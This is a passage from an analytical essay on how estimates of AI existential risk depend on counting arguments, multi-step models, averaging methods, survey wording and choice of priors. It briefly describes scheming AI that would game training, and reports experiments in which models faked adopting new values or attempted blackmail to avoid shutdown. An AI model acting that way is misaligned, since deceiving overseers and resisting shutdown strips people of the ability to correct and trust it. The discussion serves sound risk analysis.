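Training does not draw goals at random from any of these lists. In the 2026 essay *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges compares counting arguments about AI with the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare for evolution to find. Evolution rarely needs to find a protein from scratch. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light are about 96% similar, so a small change to one can produce the other. Developers likewise start from existing models and human-written data, and Gyges thinks the systems they can reach this way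 are a tiny and unusual part of all possible minds.

Some defenders of counting reply that friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any reasonable measure. But "almost any" is a claim about how many measures give that result, so it requires a way to weight the measures themselves. Even if the starting share is tiny, training could raise it enormously, because it adds a great deal of information about what people want. The probability would then depend mostly on the estimated effect of training and little on the original count.

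Gyges is less convincing about how safe this process is, and concedes that things could suddenly go wrong if developers misjudge how much a new model differs from the last one, or how well they understand their existing models. Both mistakes seem quite possible.

Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right, and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post notes that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem. Countless strange goals would have fitted the new games equally well, but the AI learned to collect the coin.

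Byrnes objects that this evidence may not apply to schemers. The game-playing AI could not have understood that it was in training, but a capable schemer would understand this and collect the coin wherever the developers put it. More varied training would then not remove the schemer's goal, although it could still make such a goal less likely to arise.

The disagreement greatly changes the estimated probability of catastrophe. If a scheming AI would cause a catastrophe 40% of the time, the strict counting argument implies a risk from scheming of close to 40%. Carlsmith's 25% chance of scheming implies a 10% risk, and Belrose and Pope's 0.1% chance implies a 0.04% risk.

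## Splitting the question into steps and averaging the answers

Multiplying the chance of scheming by the chance that scheming causes a catastrophe is a two-step argument. Many arguments about AI risk have more steps, and the number of steps can affect the result as much as the choice of scale does for a continuous quantity. If someone has no opinion about any step and gives each one even odds, the resulting probability of catastrophe depends on how many steps there are and whether catastrophe requires all of them or only one.

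| Independent steps, each at 50% | Catastrophe needs every step | Any one step is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 93.8% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Someone who gives even odds to the catastrophe itself, and thinks it needs six equally likely steps, has to give each step 89%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known argument of this kind is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He roughly defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

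| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Avoiding unintended power-seeking is much harder than building AI that seeks power but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
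| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. Low-end and high-end values for the premises gave totals of about 1% and about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

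In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Small increases would have been enough, since raising each of the first five probabilities by about a seventh (from 65% to 74%, for example, or from 40% to 46%) nearly doubles the product. The first two premises also look much more likely in late 2026 than in 2021. Setting both to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged gives 9.9%.

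Carlsmith warns that the result may depend too much on the number of premises. If people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, each extra premise pushes the total down. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also estimated the probability of avoiding catastrophe and got about 95%. He admits this is weak reassurance, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to make all the versions agree. A reader who gave every premise 50% would get 1.6% from the six-premise version and 12.5% from the three-premise version.

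Using fewer premises also has a drawback, because it can obscure how many separate things have to happen. Carlsmith thinks spelling out even more premises might be valuable.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead lists four ways humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity. Doom happens only if all four fail. Doom here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years.

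The table shows the probabilities held by five imaginary people. Each figure for a survival story assumes that the stories to its left have failed.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
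| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of 9 on the chance that each story fails, and so by a factor of 6,561 on the chance of doom, which requires all four to fail. The paper also reports a range for doom of roughly 24% to 81% for someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance of succeeding. The lower figure seems to be a slip, since four failures at 75% each give 32%, while five give 24%.

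Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, then keeping the risk of doom below 5% requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight succeeds. They think this is a lot of confidence, because each story faces serious problems. One problem for oversight is that it has to work for a long time. Even if safety methods usually keep up with AI, there may be many short periods when they don't, and humanity has to survive all of them.

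Carlsmith's argument and the survival stories both multiply probabilities to get a chance of catastrophe. A cautious reader who gives no premise or story more than 50% will get at most 1.6% from Carlsmith's argument but at least 6.25% from the survival stories.

Leonard Dung, a philosopher who has made his own argument for AI doom, recommends estimating the probability of doom from both a list of ways to survive and a list of ways to be destroyed. Either list may be incomplete, so the first gives an upper bound on the probability and the second gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

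His example of a missing story is a world with many misaligned AI systems, none of which can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond that their model does give an upper bound and that they are happy to add a fifth story, but they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their list to the reasons a friend might skip a party, where illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter cover most cases. But people know far more about why friends skip parties than about how civilisations survive AI. And for the moderate optimist, a fifth story at 50% would halve the probability of doom to 3.1%, below their 5%.

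### Svarc's defence of alignment

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc disputes one of the inputs. He argues that none of the paper's objections makes it unreasonable to be very confident in the alignment story. Nation-states have conflicting goals and seek power, but this alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. An AI might likewise want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, especially if it also has other goals, such as avoiding violence. Svarc adds that much of the cited evidence of alignment failures is old, and that many examples come from methods unlike those used to train current models.

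Cappelen and colleagues reply that peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which may not work against AI that is vastly more powerful than people. They also cite newer evidence, including experiments in which advanced models pretended to have adopted new values or attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. They say their objections were meant only to lower the probability of alignment, not to prove that it will fail.

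The outcome of this dispute greatly affects the total. If the moderate optimist raises the probability of alignment from 50% to 90%, the probability of doom falls from 6.25% to 1.25%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people who split a question into stages tend to get answers that are too low, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the standard example. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

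The *Multiple stage fallacy* entry says that a low figure may have been reasonable in 2015. Silver's mistake was more likely in his estimates for the later stages. If Trump had already passed four stages, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and 50% was too low for the remaining stages.

The same mistake is easy to make with survival stories. Suppose there is an even chance that humanity is bad at handling AI, in which case each of the four layers of protection has a 90% chance of failing, and an even chance that it is good at it, in which case each has a 10% chance. Each layer alone then has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying those four chances together gives 6.25%. But the chance that all four fail is 33%, because each failure is evidence that humanity is bad at handling AI. After the first layer fails, the second has an 82% chance of failing. Grossi (2025),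 in *What are the odds?*, likewise argues that someone with no opinion about the four layers should expect a higher probability of doom than it first seems, because of how the layers are related.

Yudkowsky, quoted by MIRI researcher Max Harms, describes two other errors. People overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

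The answer to the objection is that multiplying is correct if the probabilities are. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) · P(B given A) · P(C given A and B)

and the same holds for any number of events. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog relied on this in a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The review gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents. It then gives a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts the project down after a near miss, and 80% that the AI is able to defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. The blogger says that each figure takes the earlier failures into account, and that people often make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all.

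Harms accepts that reasoning in stages can be useful but thinks the review makes all three errors. For example, it relies partly on general uncertainty about each step, and its 2.6% leaves out people misusing AI, to which the blogger gives a separate 8%. Harms also gives an example in which general uncertainty raises the estimate of risk instead. If surviving the next century means surviving each year of it, and 99% feels about right for any single year, the chance of being killed by AI comes out at 63%.

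*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes a similar problem with lists of routes to catastrophe. Suppose there are six independent routes, each with a true probability of 2%, so the probability of catastrophe by at least one of them is 11%. Someone who finds 2% overconfident and says 10% for each route gets 47%.

The objection is a good reason to distrust a series of middling probabilities, but it doesn't show that the true probability is high. A more useful test is to group the steps differently and estimate again, ideally before looking at the first total.

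### Uncertainty about the steps

So far each step has had a single probability. But according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), researchers disagree about both the structure of catastrophe scenarios and the numbers to put into them, and they rarely model this uncertainty explicitly.

Suppose we know nothing about the probabilities of six steps, and treat each as equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The mean of each is 1/2, so the mean of the product is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, as before. The median of the product is about 0.3%. About two thirds of the possible products are below 1%. Only 3% are above 10%, but they contribute nearly a third of the mean.

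A low probability reduces the product more than a high one can offset, because no probability can exceed 100%. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the product at 1.3%.

This is the idea behind *Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Froolow, who has a background in health economics. Froolow wrote it for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15% if AGI is built, and said that moving to 3% would be a major change.

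Froolow adapted Carlsmith's premises to the fund's question and surveyed 42 readers of online forums about AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. The method for combining their answers came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picked a random respondent's answer to the first step, then a random respondent's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplied the six answers. Froolow repeated this 5,000 times and treated each product as the risk in one possible world.

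The headline result was a 1.6% risk, which matches (1/2)⁶ only by coincidence. About half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of 50% or more. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

### Two ways to average

Much of the argument that followed was about how Froolow had averaged the 5,000 products. Froolow used the geometric mean of odds, which is calculated by converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), taking the nth root of the product of the n odds, and converting the result back into a probability. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of the same products is 9.65%.

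Take two forecasts, 1% and 90%. Their arithmetic mean is 45.5%. Their odds are 1/99 and 9, so the geometric mean of the odds is

√(1/99 × 9) = 0.30

which is a probability of 0.30/1.30, or 23%.

The choice of average is again a choice of scale. The geometric mean of odds is an ordinary average taken on the scale of log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. On that scale 1% is −4.6 and 90% is 2.2, so their average is −1.2, which corresponds to 23%. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1, so changing an estimate from 1% to 0.01% has a large effect on the average.

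The arithmetic mean is the right average for betting. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone draws from an urn in which 1% of the balls are red or one in which 90% are. A ticket that pays $100 for a red ball is worth $1 in the first case and $90 in the second, so before the toss it is worth $45.50. Anyone who sells such tickets for $23 will lose an average of $22.50 on each. So if Froolow's simulated worlds really are the possibilities, the probability of catastrophe is 9.65%. This is consistent with the risk probably being below 3%, just as the coin might well pick the safer urn.

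The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify when the numbers are several experts' opinions about one event. Its defenders recommend it as a default for pooling forecasters who are about equally good, partly because it gives more weight to very confident forecasts. An arithmetic mean barely changes if one expert says 0.01% instead of 1%, though an expert who says 0.01% is claiming to know much more. Ord and others have objected to this default. The same choice between means arises when someone summarises a survey.

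Froolow thought the geometric mean fitted this case slightly better but did not insist on it, and argued that the whole distribution matters more than any average. If a house has either safe wiring, with a 1% risk of fire each year, or bad wiring, with a 50% risk, and the average risk is 10%, the owner should find out which wiring it has before buying expensive insurance.

The analogy works only if the spread of survey answers describes different ways the world could be, which is doubtful. One person might say 50% because they think survival depends on something like a coin toss. Another might say 50% because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible. Only the second person is dividing the possibilities into high-risk and low-risk worlds, but the simulation treats both answers identically.

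### Mixing different people's answers

The simulation also mixes answers from different people. Suppose Aida gives 10% to each of six steps and Bjorn gives 99%. Aida's product is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so the arithmetic mean of the two products is 47%. If we instead pick Aida's or Bjorn's answer at random for each step, the mean product is only 2.6%, because most combinations include several of Aida's low numbers.

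Froolow's respondents were much less consistent than Aida and Bjorn, but the effect is still large. The next table shows the results of applying different procedures to the same survey.

| Procedure | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average the answers to each step by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | about 17% |
| Multiply randomly mixed answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
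| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Multiply randomly mixed answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The first and last rows both use the geometric mean of odds. They differ by a factor of nearly 12 because one averages the answers before multiplying the steps together and the other multiplies first. The figure in the last row is also sensitive to a few very low answers, and it rose to about 7% when Froolow dropped the most extreme tenth of the answers to each step.

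Mixing the answers makes sense if people who are pessimistic about every step are pessimistic by temperament. But if they have a reason, such as believing that AI will be so capable that every safeguard is likely to fail, mixing discards that information. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, so about 17% is a better summary of the survey than 1.6% for someone who has to act on these answers.

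## Question wording and answer scales in surveys

Many people who answer a question about AI catastrophe have never settled on a number, so they come up with one on the spot, using cues from the answer scale. People mostly see percentages in places like election forecasts, where values from 5% to 95% are normal, and they see "1 in X" in connection with lotteries and lightning. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible but very unlikely might write 2% on one form and 1 in a million on another, without noticing that the second number is 20,000 times smaller.

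Suppose a respondent expresses "very unlikely" by picking a point one twentieth of the way up the scale she has in mind. The probability she states then depends on whether that scale is linear or logarithmic and, if it is logarithmic, on the lowest value she considers.

| Scale the respondent has in mind | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 100%, in equal steps | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 up to certainty, in equal ratios | 1 in 700 |
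| 1 in 100,000 up to certainty, in equal ratios | 1 in 56,000 |
| 1 in 10 million up to certainty, in equal ratios | 1 in 4.5 million |

### The 2022 tournament and its public survey

The most striking evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 forecasters worked through four stages between June and October. They started with private forecasts, then discussed them in teams and wrote explanations. The organisers paid prizes for good explanations. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. They counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction.

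| Median chance that AI causes extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The size of the disagreement also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and 8 times for 2100, but the gap in percentage points is more than 100 times wider for 2100.

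The organisers also asked 912 college graduates for probabilities as percentages. Their median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the experts' answers. The organisers then asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X". This form listed ten events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

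These answers are lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

The second form both switched to "1 in X" and added examples, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed to the drop. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups, with each format shown both with and without examples. The repetition could matter too, since people who get the same question again next to a list of rare events may conclude that their first answer was too high. People also gave small numbers in the percentage format, where the public's median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.001%.

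The examples probably had a large effect on the answers. In *#200*, an episode of the *80,000 Hours* podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in which the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list. Several people then chose the lowest one left. Karger isn't sure whether these people are very bad at judging small probabilities or only want to say that the risk is as low as anything on the list.

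### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), varied the wording of the question but still asked for answers as percentages. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked every respondent to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each respondent also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

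| Event | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is one kind of AI catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than AI catastrophe in general. Yet the median probability people gave for it was twice as high. The answers differed less than the medians suggest. The share of people who gave at least 10% was 47% for AI catastrophe in general and 51% for loss of control, and the median jumped because that share passed half.

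The means differ more, at 9% for an extremely bad outcome and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, even though the first event seems broader and its question assumes that very capable AI exists. The number of options may be one reason, since somebody with no opinion might give 20% to each of five outcomes but 50% to each of two.

The survey also used two methods to ask when AI would reach a milestone. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 50% point was 34 years away under the first method and 17 years away under the second. The same gap, in the same direction, appeared in 2016 and 2022.

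Suppose, for example, that such machines have a constant chance of arriving each year and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after they arrive. The chance of catastrophe within 20 years is then about 7% with the first method's median and 11% with the second's.

The gap between tasks and occupations was even larger. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the second date should not be 69 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why it is, but they point out that the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people think of obstacles.

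The dates also depend on how researchers process the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) notes that both steps require judgment.

### Whether 5% means 5%

Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in an interview that she had to be an optimist about human extinction from AI and put the probability at about 15%. If people use percentages this loosely, a median of 5% might only mean that the respondents consider the risk low.

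Katja Grace, who led the survey of researchers, argues against this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). Someone whose real guess is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to give a whole number should write 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of them meant tiny probabilities. If seeing examples of rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, those who have thought a lot about the effects of AI should have come across such examples and given lower numbers, but their answers are similar or somewhat higher.

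The argument about high answers seems right, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the whole distribution. The argument about whole numbers is weaker, because the median respondent in the public survey said 5% for extinction in general, and people from the same sample later gave answers near 1 in 15 million. Many people who have thought a lot about AI probably did so because they were already worried.

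Grace also reports that respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that the result did not come from worried researchers being more likely to respond. But it also fits the explanation that people tend to answer 5% when something seems unlikely but serious. Many of the researchers probably had no settled view. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts know little about the basic concepts of AI safety.

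Nobody seems to have tried the "1 in X" form on experts or superforecasters. Karger said in September 2024 that the Forecasting Research Institute had not, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that she knew of only one observation of the effect in any group. An institute employee, commenting on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expects the effect to be smaller among experts, most of whom already had views, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities.

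That seems likely, especially for superforecasters, whose median of 0.0001% for 2030 shows that they can express one chance in a million as a percentage. But even a far smaller effect than in the public survey could matter. If the new form lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% by a factor of only 1,000, their median would be about 1 in 260,000.

A lower answer is not necessarily more accurate. Researchers can test formats on events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings, to see which format brings people closer to the truth. Karger described early results from one such experiment, in which some formats produced more accurate answers, though only a few hundred people had taken part.

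### The Harvard audience

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky, and then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people, out of an audience of about 180, who completed surveys both before and after the event. Their median answer beforehand was 40–60%, compared with the AI researchers' 5% on nearly the same question.

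Kestin and Soares changed the question in two ways. They asked people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention, which removes some of the ways humanity might avoid a catastrophe. They also replaced the blank for a number with seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%.

The middle range is 40–60%, labelled "roughly a coin flip". If everybody had picked one of the seven ranges at random, the expected mean would have been 50%, using the midpoint of each range, and 57% of people would have chosen 40% or higher. The actual figures before the event were 50.5% and 57%. These two figures alone cannot rule out random picking, but they don't show it either, and other answers suggest that people were really worried. Kestin and Soares also counted every answer in the lowest range, under 5%, as 2.5%, so a person who believed the risk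 was 1 in 30 million would have been counted as giving a probability 750,000 times as high.

Much of the gap between the audience and the researchers probably comes from who attended the talk. Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the same wording as earlier polls. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have shifted since those polls, but people who go to a talk with that title are clearly not typical.

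The comparison before and after the talk is cleaner, because the same people answered the same questions. The median rose to 60–80%. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their answer and nobody lowered it. Eight of the ten self-described experts didn't change their answer, and the other two lowered theirs. People without a settled view seem easier to persuade, although some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

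### Agreement among language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey of researchers, word for word. The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk averaged five runs per model, which narrows the spread a little but cannot explain most of the difference.

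The agreement is not 241 separate pieces of evidence. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included the researchers' survey and articles about it, and 18% of their explanations referred to polls, experts or forecasters. Developers also use similar methods to shape how models answer. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average of n models is only as precise as the average of

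n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two independent opinions, and with ρ = 0.1 about ten. Nobody knows the true value, but the spread of the answers doesn't help to find it, since models that share a mistake will agree closely.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk treats price as a rough sign of capability, so this could mean that more capable models assess the risk as higher, or just that they recall published estimates better. Every model got the same English prompt, which asked for a probability between 0 and 1, so the study cannot show whether the 10% figure would change with a different format. Kauk suggests varying the wording and the language. It would be easy to ask for "1 in X" as well, which would test whether the models' answers are as sensitive to format as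 the public's were.

### Comparisons between risks

Changing the answer format in the public survey barely affected how AI compared with other dangers. The median for extinction caused by AI was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in the form "1 in X". Tournament participants also agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share when Hadshar and colleagues at the institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

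People therefore seem to have firmer beliefs about which risks are larger than about how large any of them is. The surveys are decent evidence that AI researchers disagree widely and that many take the risk seriously, because those findings hold under several wordings, but they are poor evidence that a typical respondent believes the chance is 5% rather than 0.05%. Respondents who had no number in mind before they saw the question may not have an exact belief that a better survey could uncover.

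## Jeffreys priors and other rules for choosing a prior

If many people have no settled probability for a survey to uncover, a formal rule might supply one. Statisticians have long looked for rules that derive a prior from the structure of a problem, so that two people with the same information get the same answer whichever quantity they use to describe the problem. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys published the best-known rule in the 1940s. It appears in his *Theory of Probability*. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008) ranks that book among the most cited foundational books of Bayesian statistics.

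### Fisher information

Jeffreys's rule uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly the data depend on the unknown quantity. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to learn how often it lands heads. The number of heads typically varies by about 5 if the true chance is 50%, and by about 1 if it is 1%. Raising the chance by one percentage point adds one expected head in both cases, but the change is much easier to notice when the count varies less, so the Fisher information is about 25 times as high at 1% as at 50%. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains that where Fisher information is low, the distribution of the data changes only slowly as the unknown quantity changes.

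Let f(x|θ) be the probability of data x if the unknown quantity equals θ. The Fisher information is

I(θ) = E[(d ln f(x|θ)/dθ)²]

The derivative is the proportional change in the probability of x as θ rises, and E averages its square over the data that θ would produce. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root:

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

To see why the result survives a change of variable, let ψ be another description of the same unknown, such as speed instead of duration. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to θ equals the derivative with respect to ψ times dψ/dθ. Squaring and averaging gives

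I(θ) = I(ψ) · (dψ/dθ)²

and taking the square root gives

√I(θ) = √I(ψ) · |dψ/dθ|

This is the change-of-variables formula for densities. Someone who applies the rule to θ and someone who applies it to ψ therefore agree on the probability of every set of possibilities, whereas they would disagree if each chose a uniform prior over their own parameter.

### The prior for a yes-or-no event

Suppose an event happens with unknown probability p in each trial. If it happens, ln f is ln p, which has derivative 1/p. If it does not, ln f is ln(1 − p), which has derivative −1/(1 − p). Weighting the squares by how often each case occurs gives

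I(p) = p · 1/p² + (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p)² = 1/[p(1 − p)]

With n independent trials, the information is n times as large, but this doesn't change the prior's shape. The Jeffreys prior is therefore proportional to 1/√[p(1 − p)], which is the beta prior with a = b = 1/2. It puts 6.4% of its probability on values of p below 1%, compared with 1% under a uniform prior. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) repeats the derivation with log-odds in place of p and confirms that the two versions match.

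Jeffreys's rule still involves a choice of scale. It in effect puts a flat prior on whichever scale makes neighbouring values equally easy to tell apart with data, wherever they lie. The Jeffreys prior for p is flat on the angle whose sine is √p.

Laplace's uniform prior is flat on p itself. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a third prior, which is flat on log-odds and corresponds to a = b = 0. It puts so much weight near 0 and 1 that its total is infinite, which makes it an improper prior. It is defensible in special cases, such as when a chemist drops an unfamiliar compound into water and expects it to dissolve either every time or never. But the Haldane prior makes the chance of success equal to the success rate so far, and Davidson points out that someone who had seen the sun rise only three times would be certain that it would rise the next day.

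### Seventy years without a catastrophe

Researchers have worked on AI for 70 years, counting from 1956, and no AI catastrophe has happened. Treat each year as an identical trial with the same unknown chance p of catastrophe. By the rule for beta priors, the chance in the next year is a/(a + b + 70). To get the chance over 75 years, roughly the rest of the century, multiply the chances of getting through each year, given that the earlier years passed safely, and subtract the product from 1. The result is close to

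1 − (70/145)ᵃ

| Prior | Flat on | a and b | Next year | Next 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | p | 1 | 1.4% | 51% |
| Jeffreys | angle whose sine is √p | 1/2 | 0.7% | 30% |
| Haldane | log-odds of p | 0 | 0% | 0% |

All three priors arguably express ignorance about p, but they give probabilities ranging from zero to more than half. The approximate formula has the same form as the Pareto distribution for alignment difficulty, so choosing among these priors amounts to choosing the exponent a.

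Treating each month as a trial changes the 75-year figures by less than half a percentage point. The number of possible outcomes matters more, because the Jeffreys prior adds half an imaginary case of each outcome to the record. If we divide AI catastrophe into extinction and permanent disempowerment, each gets half a case, and the chance of either rises from 0.7% to 1.4% for the next year and from 30% to 52% for the next 75 years.

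The answer also depends on the plan for collecting data, because Fisher information averages over everything that could have been observed. The calculation above assumes that someone decided in advance to watch for 70 years. If the plan was to watch until the first catastrophe, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/[p√(1 − p)]. Here a = 0, so the probability of catastrophe falls to zero. Many statisticians object to a rule that gives different answers for the same 70 uneventful years. For extinction, watching until the first catastrophe is arguably the better description, since nobody would be left to continue the record.

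A bigger problem is that the trials are not identical. The programs of the 1960s could play draughts and prove simple theorems but had no way to overpower humanity, so their harmlessness is almost no evidence about the safety of AI systems in 2050. We could instead count only the years in which AI might have been dangerous, but then the result would depend on which year we start from.

| Years that count as trials | Laplace, next 75 years | Jeffreys, next 75 years | Haldane, next 75 years |
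|---|---|---|---|
| 70, since 1956 | 51% | 30% | 0% |
| 4, since the release of ChatGPT | 94% | 77% | 0% |
| None yet | 99% | 93% | undefined |

The figures in the lower rows are high because both priors give substantial weight to the possibility that a catastrophe is very likely in any given year, and a short record does little to rule this out. These figures are not evidence of danger. Even with a fixed starting date, the chance per year would probably change as AI becomes more capable and as safety methods improve.

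Davidson acknowledges that AGI development does not literally consist of identical trials either. He defends the framework because each version implies a distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and people can judge that distribution directly. One could do the same for catastrophe, but then people's judgments about AI, rather than Jeffreys's rule, would determine the answer. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the sensible advice that if the choice among such priors has a pronounced effect on the answer, one probably needs to bring in subjective information.

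### Events with no data

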